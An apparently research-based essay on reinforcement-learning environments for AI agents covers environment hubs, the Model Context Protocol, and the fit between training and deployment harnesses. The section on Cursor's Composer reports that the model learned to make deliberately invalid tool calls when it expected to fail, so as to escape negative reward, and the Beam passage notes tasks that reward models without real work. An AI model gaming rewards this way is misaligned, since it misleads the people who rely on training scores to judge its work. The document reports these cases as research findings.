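The OpenEnv, verifiers v1 and NeMo Gym standards leave nearly all of the model's text to the harness and the chat template. If environments built with them look alike to an agent, the defaults and examples in the last column, which no standard requires, are more likely causes.

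It is unknown how often authors keep these defaults, but copying them takes little effort. A command in verifiers creates a new package with three files, and Prime Intellect's basic example loads GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. NVIDIA starts newcomers with multiple-choice questions. The v1 preview of verifiers can run many kinds of agent, but its default harness keeps the familiar loop of a system prompt and tools, as AI Engineer reports from a conference talk. Kolavi and colleagues had Claude write a Wordle environment for all six frameworks in a single session, and a coding agent that works from the documentation may well reproduce the patterns in it.

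Some defaults can shape the agent without appearing in its prompt. The example tool environment in Prime Intellect's guide sets `max_turns=10`. An agent that needs twelve turns to finish a task fails there, so training favors short attempts even if the prompt doesn't mention a limit. Newer sample code from Prime Intellect allows 100 turns. Developers who started from different examples would train agents for quite different lengths of work, perhaps without having thought about it.

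Scoring code can also dictate the format of a model's final answer. The library's ready-made math scorer looks for the answer inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a box around a formula. A sample report from *rlenv_audit*, a tool that checks packages from the Hub, describes a GSM8K environment where a correct answer without the box receives no reward. A model trained on many environments with this scorer will learn to box its answers. This convention comes from the shared scorer, and neither the environment API nor the tool protocol requires it.

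### What the counts count

In mid-November 2026, Prime Intellect reported more than 2,500 community environments on the Hub. This figure is hard to compare with others because "environment" has no agreed size. Epoch AI, a research organization, notes that a copy of Excel might support hundreds of tasks, whereas coding environments commonly contain one task each. The "365,000+ environments" in the title of Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* are tasks in 23 tasksets. OpenEnv's *Environments* lists the collection from *Agent World Model*, which has 1,000 generated environments and 10,000 tasks, as a single entry.

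| Collection | Published figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Environments Hub | More than 2,500 (November 2026) | Community environments |
| Prime Intellect's agentic tasksets | About 365,000 (July 2026) | Tasks, in 23 tasksets |
| Hugging Face Spaces | More than 4,000 (May 2026) | MCP-compatible applications, not necessarily OpenEnv environments |
| OpenReward | More than 330 (May 2026) | Hosted environments |
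| *Agent World Model* | 1,000 | Generated environments, in one OpenEnv entry |

The May figures come from Kolavi and colleagues. OpenReward is the platform of General Reasoning, the company behind ORS.

Large totals can also come mostly from a few sources. SWE-smith, which plants bugs in working software, supplies 83,519 of the 365,000 tasks, and the four largest tasksets supply about 62%. Two tasks drawn at random would come from the same taskset about one time in eight, the same rate as in a collection of eight equally sized tasksets. Software engineering accounts for 54% of the tasks, web research for 38% and terminal work for 8%. These figures describe one curated collection and may not be typical of the Hub's 2,500 packages.

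### Cheap reuse, and the work it leaves

One argument for a hub is that a common interface requires far fewer adapters. If five training programs each need their own adapter for 1,000 environments, developers must write 5,000 adapters. With a common interface, each program and each environment needs only one, for a total of 1,005. A small team can then train on environments it could not have built itself, and can add new ones soon after their release.

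Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work as an organization of agents, using 147 environments on OpenReward. These contain about 2.2 million tasks, of which the training run sampled 30,509. The team added many of the open environments partway through training, as other groups published them. This is only a limited example of a small team relying on other people's work, because Zarov and colleagues belong to General Reasoning, which runs OpenReward, and they built most of the environments themselves.

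The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found no open terminal tasks good enough for its purposes. Nearly all of them had problems. Some had incomplete task descriptions, some lacked reference solutions, and some let the model earn rewards without doing the work. Fixing them took significant effort. The report's own tasks vary in 14 properties, such as the intent and the starting state, with 244 subproperties, and have instructions in seven styles.

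Prime Intellect's checks suggest how widespread the problem is. For each coding task, it checked that the tests passed with the reference solution and failed with no solution. Some datasets lost few tasks, such as R2E-Gym, where 4,522 of 4,578 remained. In Multi-SWE, 2,232 of 4,703 remained, and in SWE-rebench V2 only 6,275 of 32,079, although the filtering of SWE-rebench V2 included other steps as well.

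A hub can save teams from repeating this work, since one team cleans a dataset and everyone else downloads the result, but they also inherit that team's decisions. For example, Prime Intellect removed whole programming languages from SWE-rebench V2 because their software images were broken. This was sensible, since a model learns nothing useful from broken tasks, but users of the default version now train on fewer languages than the original offered.

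### Whether hubs make environments alike

The 23 tasksets show how a hub can reduce structural variety. Before Prime Intellect integrated them, each came with its own harness, image conventions and grading scripts. The company kept the original grading and standardized nearly everything around it. A trainer who ran every dataset in its original harness would have had varied interfaces by accident. In the integrated version, the variety depends on how many harnesses the trainer chooses. Most of the search tasksets, for instance, contain only questions and scoring, so the harness has to supply the search tool.

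Organized contributions can have the same effect. When Prime Intellect launched the Hub, it offered bounties for environments that would help INTELLECT-3 with coding and agentic tasks. For the first round of an OpenEnv hackathon in April 2026, Scaler asked entrants to choose one of four or five problem statements, generate the project's files from a template, and fill them in. The entries would therefore share a handful of subjects and much of their starting code, however many people took part.

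Environment authors may also converge without being told what to build. *K2-Horizon* (2026) used AI agents to turn source material into training tasks, and agents working in parallel on the same source settled on the same few types of problem. In materials science, most tasks came to involve elastic tensors and Debye temperatures. Giving each agent its own subfield corrected this. The experiment concerns the content of tasks, not their interfaces, and people browsing a hub aren't copies of one model, so it is at most an analogy for how templates affect interfaces.

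Some popular datasets appear in more than one place. Zarov and colleagues name ten open sources of environments for Avalon-M1, and four of them (SWE-rebench V2, R2E-Gym, Terminal-Lego and TMax) are also among Prime Intellect's 23 tasksets. But agents can work on the same tasks through different interfaces. In Avalon-M1's harness, a chief executive agent can hire up to eight specialists, who coordinate through a message board and a common archive. A fifth of the training attempts used a single agent, and the rest used organizations. An ordinary coding agent could train on the same R2E-Gym task and share almost nothing with this setup except the repository and the tests.

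These examples show that hubs could make environments more alike, but not how much they do. No audit appears to break down the contents of the Environments Hub or OpenEnv's catalog by task type, number of turns, tool use, duplication or downloads.

*rlenv_audit* comes closest in its methods. It scores one environment at a time on six checks. To test the reward, a coding agent writes about 20 right, wrong and oddly formatted answers and compares the environment's scores with its own judgment. Another check looks for near-matches between the environment's tasks and datasets the user names. Running that check across a whole hub could find duplicates, but the tool's developers have published no such results.

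Classifying the contents would also be feasible. For *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of the research literature on environments, human annotators labeled more than 200 influential papers, and a language model processed 1,983 others, with a manual check of 5%. The same method could cover 2,500 packages. An auditor would need to run each environment as well as read its description, to record the messages the agent receives, the tools it calls and how attempts end.

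The audit would also need to weight packages by how much they are used in training, because a hub could contain thousands of very different packages while most training runs used the same ten. Downloads would be only a rough guide to use, since a developer may install a package to evaluate a model once. If the audit found uniformity, the hub might not be the cause, because authors may have been copying the same chat format and turn limits from one another before any hub existed. Comparing hub packages with their original releases would help to separate the two explanations. Prime Intellect's 23 tasksets would be a good place to start, since most of them began as independent projects.

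## What the Model Context Protocol fixes and what it leaves open

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, and several training systems now also use it to connect models with their environments. MCP does not ensure that agents trained this way all learn the same interface, because the application still decides what the model reads, and the server's developer decides which tools exist and how they behave.

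### The exchange between host and server

In MCP's terms, the application that runs the agent is the host. The host runs a client for each server to exchange messages with it. Servers offer tools and can also offer resources, such as files that the client can read. Some features are optional. The capability rules in Model Context Protocol (2026) have clients and servers declare which features they support, and both must respect these declarations.

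Besides the name, description and input schema, an entry in the server's tool list may have an output schema, which describes the result, and annotations, for instance that a tool only reads data. To book the standup, the client sends this call (metadata omitted):

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "events_insert",
            "arguments": {"calendarId": "primary",
                          "summary": "Team Standup", ...}}}
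```

The server creates the event and returns:

```
{"resultType": "complete",
 "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Event created: Team Standup"}],
 "isError": false}
```

Under the Model Context Protocol, a server that receives an invalid date in a tool call returns a result with `isError` set to true and an explanation that the model can use to correct the call. If the requested tool doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error instead. Clients should show the model the explanation of the invalid date, but they can choose whether to show it a protocol error. Two compliant applications might therefore handle a misspelled tool name differently, with only one showing the model the error.

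A server can also request missing information. If the calendar server needs a choice of calendar, it can return `input_required` with a question. The client gets an answer from the user and repeats the original call with the answer attached. This exchange does not have to involve the model.

### Revisions and governance

MCP revisions are named by date. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts the newest as the fifth. The table pairs the official change lists (Model Context Protocol, 2025; Model Context Protocol, 2026) with each revision's likely effect on the model.

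| Revision | Main changes | Likely effect on what the model reads or writes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | First version | Any compatible application can offer the model a server's tools |
| 26 March 2025 | Authorization rules, a new way to connect over HTTP, tool annotations | Little, unless the host shows the annotations |
| 18 June 2025 | Structured results; servers can ask users for information | Results may appear as JSON instead of prose |
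| 25 November 2025 | A default version of JSON Schema; formal governance | Almost none |
| 28 July 2026 | No sessions or opening handshake; a stable order for tool lists | The model may have to carry identifiers from one call to the next |

Most of these changes concern the connection between programs, but a technical rule can still create a fixed interface feature, one that never varies during training. Since July 2026, the protocol has recommended that servers list their tools in the same order every time, so that applications can reuse cached prompts. An agent that trains on one server will therefore usually see its tools in the same positions.

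Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in late 2025, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. A group of Core Maintainers sets the protocol's direction with working groups that review proposed changes. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap schedules the next revision for 30 March 2027, the first in a six-month cycle. Deprecated features remain for at least twelve months, so deployed agents are likely to encounter servers from more than one revision.

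### From the tool list to the model's text

Under the specification, applications may present tools "through any interface pattern that suits their needs". Four applications could connect to the same calendar server and describe its booking tool to the model in four ways:

| Format | What the model might read |
|---|---|
| JSON | `{"name": "events_insert", "parameters": {"summary": "string", "start": "string"}}` |
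| XML | `<tool name="events_insert"><param name="summary" type="string"/>...</tool>` |
| Markdown | **events_insert**: creates an event. Give it a `summary` and a `start` time. |
| Python | `def events_insert(summary: str, start: str) -> Event` |

One program can describe a tool in several formats from a single definition. *AgentOrchestra* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool manager that automatically writes a function-calling schema, a natural-language description and a typed argument schema for each tool.

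Results can differ in content as well as format. The June 2025 revision added structured output to the existing text output (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and a server may return both. In an example in the current specification, the text gives two users' names and email addresses, while the structured version also gives their IDs. An agent that needs an ID for its next call can continue in an application that shows the structured version but may get stuck in one that shows only the text. Servers should also include the full JSON in the text for compatibility, but this example doesn't.

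A Model Context Protocol server can return two kinds of output, but its developer can't find out which one a given application will show to the model, according to the announcement of the protocol's August 2026 roadmap. The roadmap reports that having two kinds of output has confused developers and led to diverging implementations. The maintainers plan to redesign this part of the protocol.

### What server developers decide

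The rules for tool names cover little more than length and permitted characters. The specification lists `getUser`, `DATA_EXPORT_v2` and `admin.tools.list` as valid names. If two servers each have a tool named `search`, the application should tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix. The same tool may therefore have different names in different applications.

Developers also choose how many tools to divide the work into. Turing's calendar server has more than 25 tools, but the one in PROVE, the training system from *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026), has 17. PROVE's file system server has 40 tools, while other agents work with files through a single shell tool. A tool's description may be one vague line or may explain every parameter, and an error message may include instructions for fixing the call or state only that it failed.

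Research collections of MCP servers give some idea of the range. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated the *Agent World Model* environments and compared them with earlier collections, including MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real MCP servers. In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search for documentation of real online services and build working copies of those services.

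| Collection | Environments or servers | Average number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent World Model* | 1,000 | 35.1 |
| PROVE | 20 | 17.2 |
| MCP-Universe | 11 | 12.1 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 9.9 |

Tool names vary even more. In *Agent World Model*, the average overlap between the tool names of two environments is 0.004, where 1 means identical sets. However, researchers built or selected all four collections, so these figures may not be typical of public servers. The official registry of public servers had close to 2,000 entries in November 2025, according to Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025), but this count does not measure how much their tools differ. According to the maintainers, most public implementations are alike in not having adopted the annotations that mark the intended audience and priority of a piece of content.

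The application helps determine how many tools the model sees. If it shows the model all the tools on a server that has a hundred, the model has to read a hundred definitions before the user has asked anything, and it tends to make worse choices as the list grows. The protocol's maintainers are working on progressive discovery, in which a server would first offer a small selection and reveal more as the conversation becomes more specific. Some applications and training systems already do something similar by giving the model a function for looking up tools.

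### Training behind one protocol

*Agent World Model* is the largest of these collections and uses a single MCP interface for training. GPT-5 wrote 1,000 app scenarios based on the names of 100 popular websites. For each scenario, it wrote ten tasks, then a database to support them and tools to read and change the data. The pipeline ran each piece of code and returned any errors to GPT-5 for repair, up to five times.

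Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 526 of the environments. A completed task earned a reward of 1, and a partly completed one earned 0.1. A tool call in the wrong format ended the attempt with a reward of −1. The agents called every tool through two functions, `list_tools` and `call_tool`. These are ordinary functions that the harness offers to the model, not the protocol's own messages, despite their names.

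Wang and colleagues tested the models on three benchmarks they had not trained on: BFCLv3, which tests function calling, τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and MCP-Universe. The scores of the 8-billion-parameter model rose on all three:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 53.83 | 65.94 |
| τ²-bench (pass@1) | 26.44 | 33.45 |
| MCP-Universe | 6.70 | 11.17 |

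Wang and colleagues adapted all three benchmarks to the same two functions used in training, so only the tools and tasks were new to the trained models. The untrained models had to use these functions too, so part of the improvement may come from learning to use them correctly. On BFCLv3, the trained 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on the simplest tasks and only 1.1 on the hardest, as one would expect if it had mainly learned the format. But another result suggests that learning the format doesn't explain the whole improvement. A second model, trained on the same tasks and tools but with GPT-5 simulating the tool results, would have had similar practice with the format, yet it scored 52.53 on BFCLv3, slightly below the untrained model.

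Training the 4-billion-parameter model on only 10 environments made it much worse, but training it on 100 improved it substantially, and training it on 526 improved it further. This is evidence that content diversity helps when the interface stays the same.

Wang and colleagues changed the interface in one of their experiments. During the main training runs, the harness showed the model only the last three turns of its history. When they tested the 4-billion-parameter model with its full history instead, its pass@1 on τ²-bench fell from 22.57% to 9.35%, below the 15.83% it had scored before any training. The score of a model trained with the full history barely changed when they shortened the history for the test (15.92% to 16.10%). An agent can thus depend heavily on a feature of its interface that MCP doesn't cover, since the host decides how much history to keep. The experiment used one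 model size and one window length, so the asymmetry may not hold for others.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Universe RL*, use MCP as the connection to every environment, so that a trainer can add any existing MCP server without writing new integration code. They trained gpt-oss-20b in three domains, changing only the task specification:

| Domain | Tools | Success rate during training | Average response length, in tokens |
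|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | One shell tool | 0.11 to 0.43 | 13,000 to 33,000 |
| Web research | Web search and page reading | 0.22 to 0.52 | Under 3,000 to about 40,000 |
| Everyday apps, from *Agent World Model* | Each app's own tools | 0.48 to 0.55 | 1,000 to over 5,000 |

These figures come from the training tasks. They show that the framework works in quite different domains, but not how well the agents would handle new tools or a new interface. The runs also produced a separate agent for each of the three domains, so no single agent was trained in more than one.

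PROVE used MCP differently, giving the model each tool's definition directly in OpenAI's function-calling format and varying which tools and details it saw. It added three to eight unrelated tools 40% of the time, and removed the lists of permitted values from parameter schemas 30% of the time. It sometimes hid tools that the task required, so that the model would learn to ask for clarification or decline. After training on about 13,500 examples, Qwen3-4B gained 10.2 points on the multi-turn part of BFCL and 3.6 on τ²-bench, while IBM's Granite-4.1-8B gained 0.1 and 6.4. EnvFactory's models improved by up to 15% on BFCLv3 and 8.6% on MCP-Atlas, another benchmark with real MCP tools, after training on data from only 85 environments.

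Both sets of results are gains over an untrained model on unfamiliar tools, and neither includes a comparison across two interfaces. They also do not show how much of PROVE's improvement came from varying the tool lists.

The term "MCP training" therefore covers agents whose interface is two general functions, a long list of specific tools, or only a shell.

### Environment state and relations between tools

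Zhang and colleagues object that MCP describes individual tools but not the environment they belong to. In their account, MCP tools are stateless functions with weak or implicit relations to one another, and the application has to manage the browser session or file system behind them. Developers then write new connecting code whenever they move an agent to another environment or run several copies in parallel.

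The proposed alternative, the Environment Context Protocol, defines each environment by what an agent can observe and do there. It turns the environment's actions into tools that share a state, and it sets conditions that must hold before and after each action. In a programming environment, for example, the compiler tool would work on the code that the editing tool had just changed.

MCP tools can keep state between calls, so describing them as stateless is too strong. A calendar server keeps its events, and nearly all of PROVE's 20 servers store changes such as transfers, bookings or edited files. However, the protocol lacks a built-in way to connect one call with earlier ones. Until July 2026, servers that communicated over HTTP could use a session ID for this, which the application handled without involving the model, but the newest revision removed it.

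The recommended replacement is a handle, an identifier that one tool returns and another accepts. In the specification's example, a tool named `create_basket` returns a `basket_id`, which the agent passes to `add_item`. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement argues that handles work better than hidden session state because the model can see them and pass them between tools, but it gives no measurements. The agent also has to remember the ID, which can be difficult if the harness deletes old messages. With a history of only three turns, an agent might create a basket and later lose the only reference to it.

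The newest revision partly addresses the objection about state by making some of the state visible. It does less to describe relations between tools. The protocol treats a handle as an ordinary string, and no field specifies that `add_item` needs an ID from `create_basket`. An output schema can help a program guess this connection from matching names, but it doesn't express the order of calls or the conditions for using a tool.

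Two of the training systems had to reconstruct the relations between tools. PROVE has a language model judge, for every pair of tools on a server, whether one needs the other's output or has to run after it for some other reason. The 40-tool file system has 780 such pairs. EnvFactory first matches outputs and inputs with similar meanings, then has a language model add missing links and remove false ones. Matching alone would miss a tool such as `delete_all_notes`, which takes no parameters and returns no data.

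The July 2026 revision also prevents a server from updating its tool list after each request to show an agent what it can do next. The list may change over time, but not as a side effect of other requests on the connection. For example, a shop can't add a `checkout` tool when the agent puts something in its basket. To tell an agent which actions are valid at every step, as BabyAI does, an MCP server would have to put that information in its tool results or let the agent find out from error messages.

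MCP's larger omission for training is environment control. It has no standard command to reset a calendar, isolate one attempt from another or return a reward. MCP-Universe RL adds its own functions to create, reset and destroy environments, PROVE gives every attempt a separate session ID, and OpenEnv puts these controls in its simulation mode. The objection is therefore right about what MCP covers, but trainers can add the missing functions without replacing the protocol.

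It is uncertain whether the alternative produces better agents. AgentOrchestra scored 89.04% on the test set of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, but the score can't be credited to the environment protocol alone, because the system also has a central planner, specialized sub-agents and a module that revises its own prompts and code. A standard for state and preconditions might well make planning easier, but if the harness showed this information to the model in one standard form, another part of the agent's training would also become uniform. Under MCP, servers can handle state in different ways, so an agent that trains on many of them has to learn how each one works from its descriptions and results.

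## Does a shared interface make training match deployment?

One of the main arguments for a shared interface is that agents should do better at work they have practiced under the conditions of use. Hugging Face's goal of using the same OpenEnv environment for training and deployment reflects this argument. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in coding agent, trains its Composer models in the harness its customers use, to minimize the mismatch between training and use.

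For an open standard such as MCP, the argument needs four premises:

1. Deployed agents use the standard.
2. The standard fixes what the model sees.
3. Training in the interface of use raises performance there.
4. The interface stays stable while the model is in service.

When a company trains a model for its own product, every user of the product runs its harness, and the harness determines what the model reads. Adoption and completeness therefore aren't in doubt, and the argument depends only on whether such training works and how long the product stays the same.

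### Whether deployed agents use the standard

ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls over MCP in August 2026 as in January, according to *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) by the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol. The foundation reports growth rates, but not the starting level or the share of all agents' tool calls that go through MCP.

For coding agents, that share could be small, because a shell gives them access to most of what they need. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coding harnesses on the same six operations on a private GitHub repository, such as creating a branch and opening a pull request. Two of the harnesses, Pi and Tau, have no MCP support and completed every run through the command line. The other five also had GitHub's official 44-tool MCP server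 attached, but agents often ignored the interface they were supposed to use. The study covered a single task that suits the command line well. An agent that has to look up a customer record may have no command-line program to use.

OpenAI's advice also treats MCP as secondary for coding. Its developer guide, *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, recommends the company's own tools for the shell, file edits and plans, and warns that MCP and other custom tools need more tuning and experimentation. The premise that agents use the same interface in training and deployment is more plausible for assistants that connect to many online services. It fails for the environment API, because OpenEnv's production mode removes the functions that start and advance an episode.

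### Whether the standard fixes what the model sees

MCP leaves tool names, descriptions and their presentation to developers, and some products vary the presentation on purpose. According to Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness*, Cursor gives each model the kind of editing tool it had in training. OpenAI's models were trained to edit files by writing patches, and Anthropic's by replacing one string with another. Either model could use either tool, but using the unfamiliar one takes extra reasoning tokens and leads to more mistakes. Cursor also writes different prompts for different providers and model versions.

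Some features with large effects are outside the protocol. Reasoning models write hidden reasoning between tool calls, and they lose it unless the harness sends it back with the next request. When Cursor (2025) removed this reasoning from GPT-5-Codex's history, performance on Cursor's internal benchmark fell by 30%. OpenAI had measured a loss of only 3% for the general-purpose GPT-5, though on a different benchmark.

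Even a valid call can have different effects on different versions of a server. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two versions of GitHub's MCP server. When a request to create a repository gives only a name, version 1.3.0 creates a public repository and version 1.4.0 creates a private one. An agent that learned to rely on the newer default could publish confidential code by sending the older server the same call that succeeded in training. Setting `private` to true in the call keeps the repository private in both versions.

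A shared interface does not by itself make training match deployment. A trainer who uses the same version of a server in both gets the same tool names, descriptions and schemas, but the harness must also present them in the same way.

### Polar and the model API

The effect of training a model in the interface it will be used with is easiest to study with a finished agent product. Such a product has its own loop, prompts and rules for managing context, and its developer may distribute it only as a closed binary. Training systems have usually required people to rewrite an agent to fit the trainer. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the agent as a black-box harness that the trainer runs unchanged.

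Their system, which comes from NVIDIA, takes advantage of the fact that every harness has to call a model. Polar starts the harness in a container and sets its model address to a proxy, a program that passes messages between the two. For each request, the proxy does the following:

1. It detects which of four API formats the harness uses: two from OpenAI, one from Anthropic or one from Google.
2. It converts the request to a common format and forwards it to the model in training.
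3. It records the exact tokens the model read and wrote, with the log probability of each token it wrote.
4. It converts the reply back to the format the harness expects.

Claude Code, for instance, receives replies in Anthropic's format even though a Qwen model wrote them.

The proxy has to record tokens, not just text, because a tokenizer can split the same text differently the second time. The update would then change the probabilities of tokens the model never produced. After the attempt, Polar joins the recorded calls into longer sequences. If *p*ᵢ is the prompt of call *i*, measured in tokens, the next call can join the same sequence only if its prompt begins with all of *p*ᵢ:

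*p*ᵢ₊₁[1 : |*p*ᵢ|] = *p*ᵢ

Polar cannot join calls when the harness has compressed its history or started a sub-agent, so it begins a new sequence. Over three training steps, joining calls cut the number of updates from 1,185 to 218 and the time from 189.5 minutes to 35.2.

MiniMax's *Forge* (2026) had described a similar gateway a few months earlier. The company used it to train its M2.5 model in hundreds of kinds of harness, including the coding agent OpenCode, which it treated as a black box. *Forge* also describes how a mismatch between training and deployment hurts performance. If a harness compresses the history only in deployment, the model faces sudden changes of context that never occurred in training.

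To test Polar, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B separately in four coding harnesses: OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code, Alibaba's Qwen Code, and Pi. Each run started from the same weights and made one pass through the same 293 software tasks, with 16 attempts at each. They tested each model in the harness it was trained in on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The table gives pass@1 on the benchmark and the average reward on the training tasks.

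| Harness | Benchmark, before training | Benchmark, after training | Gain (points) | Training reward, first ten steps | Training reward, last ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 | 9.5% | 54.5% |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 | 28.8% | 67.0% |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 | 61.6% | 66.0% |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 | 61.6% | 76.2% |

Before training, the same model solved 171 issues in Pi and only 19 in Codex, so its main problem in Codex can't have been a lack of programming skill. Codex has a different action format, patch format and way of managing context. Xu and colleagues attribute the large gain in Codex to the model's unfamiliarity with this interface, which left a lot for training to correct. In Qwen Code, the model had much less to learn about the interface, and it gained three issues out of 500, which could easily be chance.

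Even after training, however, the model solved fewer issues in Codex than the untrained model did in any of the other three harnesses. A developer free to switch harnesses would have gained more by doing so than by training the model. Matching training to deployment matters most to someone who has to use a particular product.

Training reward also rose much more than the benchmark scores, by 38.2 points in Claude Code compared with 4.8. The first and last ten steps each covered only about 40 tasks, and the tasks were different, so the last ones may have happened to be easier, which would explain part of the rise. The model may also have learned things that helped with the training tasks but not with the benchmark.

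### How much of the gain depends on the match

Xu and colleagues tested each of their four trained models only in the harness it was trained in. The models' gains therefore combine learning to use a particular harness with getting better at software repair in general. Separating the two effects would have required testing every model in all four harnesses, for 16 combinations instead of four.

*Orchard*, whose models did far worse outside the harness they trained in, suggests that the harness-specific part can be large. Two later papers give further evidence:

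- *Harness-S* (2026) moved Qwen3.5-4B models to Claude Code and OpenClaw without further training. The model trained with the paper's method kept its lead over the others but scored lower than in its original harness. Those two harnesses may simply have been harder for it, since no model trained in them was there for comparison.
- *CoTrace* (2026) developed a harness and a model together. After supervised training, the model solved 24.7% of tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software issues, with a third-party harness and 35.0% with the one developed alongside it. The number of attempts that ended without any patch fell from 155 to 64, so many of the extra failures in the third-party harness came from not handing in an answer at all.

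Practice in the right harness does not guarantee much improvement either. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of less than one point in the harnesses used for training, while average success differed by 7.13 points between the best and worst of those harnesses. There is good evidence that such practice helps when the harness is unfamiliar to the model, but little evidence that it helps when the model already handles the harness well.

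### Developers who train inside their own products

Cursor designed Composer 2's training to match its product closely. It started from Kimi K2.5, an open model, trained it further on code and then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. The environments ran on the same platform as Cursor's cloud agents, and a separate copy of the production backend supplied the tools. But Cursor deliberately checks tool arguments more strictly in training than in the product, to make the model more precise, and removes certain tools.

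Scores in Cursor's harness rose after training, but part of the rise may come from correcting a poor fit between the model and the harness. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness and Composer 2 scored 73.7%, but the published score for Kimi K2.5 in its developer's own setup was 73.0%. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Composer 2 scored 61.7%, compared with 47.3% for Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness and 50.8% in its developer's setup. An unfamiliar harness can't explain much of that improvement. Cursor didn't report the same training in a different harness, so we don't know how much training in the deployment harness contributed.

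Cursor has gone further by training on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person who directs the agent. So they deploy a version of the model, turn users' reactions into rewards, and release an updated version as often as every five hours. In a test with Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

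A real interface and real users don't guarantee a realistic reward. When training Composer, Cursor at first discarded attempts that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, because this avoided a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

OpenAI describes GPT-5.3-Codex as optimized for coding in Codex "or similar environments". It trained the model to edit files in its `apply_patch` format and to follow AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the Codex command-line program inserts into the conversation. According to Cursor, Codex models have only a limited set of tools in training and learn to search, read and edit through the shell. OpenAI worked with Cursor to make Cursor's tools and prompts more like those of Codex. As a result, Cursor gave its tools names closer to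 shell commands, such as `rg`, for all the models it offers.

### The product as a private standard

When a company trains a model inside its own product, the product's interface becomes a private standard. Other developers benefit from the training only if they imitate that interface, and the company can change it without asking them. An open standard such as MCP has public rules and a public process for changing them, so no company's product has an automatic advantage. However, it can't match training to deployment as closely as training inside the product can.

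Private standards differ in how easy they are to copy. The Codex command-line program is open source, and OpenAI recommends it as the best reference for other developers. Claude Code is closed source, which may cause problems like one seen in Pi. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) reports that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes add invented fields such as `requireUnique` when they use Pi's editing tool. The edits are usually correct, but Pi rejects the calls because they don't match the tool's schema. Older Claude models don't make this mistake. When Opus 4.8 continued one user's session, about 20% of its attempts failed this way, but a fresh request to edit a file never reproduced the error.

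Ronacher suspects that the newer models were trained in Claude Code or something like it. Claude Code's editing tool has a simpler structure, and the program silently removes unknown fields, so a stray field in training would not reduce the reward. This fits the pattern and would also explain why Cursor makes its checks stricter in training. It remains a hypothesis, because Anthropic's training environments aren't public and nobody has trained the same model with and without the lenient checks. Developers can turn on a strict mode that prevents the model from writing fields outside the schema, which eliminated the error in Ronacher's tests.

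Private standards also complicate comparisons between models. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.8% on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's harness, whereas OpenAI reported 77.3%. OpenAI's safety filters refused three tasks, which Cursor counted as failures, but this explains only part of the difference. A leaderboard that runs every model in one company's harness may partly measure familiarity with that harness. However, a developer's own setup isn't always the best one for its model. GLM-5, an open model, scored 59.6% in Cursor's harness and 56.2% in its developer's published result.

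### Whether the interface stays stable

Products can change while a model's weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code in the spring of 2026 that made its answers worse:

| Date | Change | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 7 April |
| 26 March | A faulty update kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 10 April |
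| 16 April | A new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies | 20 April |

The new line in the prompt had passed several weeks of internal testing, but it lowered scores on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

These were mistakes, but frequent change is normal. Claude Code was at version 2.1.116 on 20 April, and Alier Forment and colleagues used version 2.1.220 in a study published in August. Cursor also tests variants of its harness on live users, as Heule and Katz explain, so two customers may have different interfaces on the same day. The recommended interface also changes with the model. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) advised developers to give GPT-5-Codex only a terminal and `apply_patch`. The prompt in its guide to GPT-5.3-Codex instead instructs the model to use a dedicated tool rather than the shell whenever one exists.

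Open standards don't keep the tools behind them stable either. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) examined the histories of 515 MCP servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and retired another 22.1%. The protocol changes too, and its July 2026 revision may require models to carry identifiers that applications used to handle.

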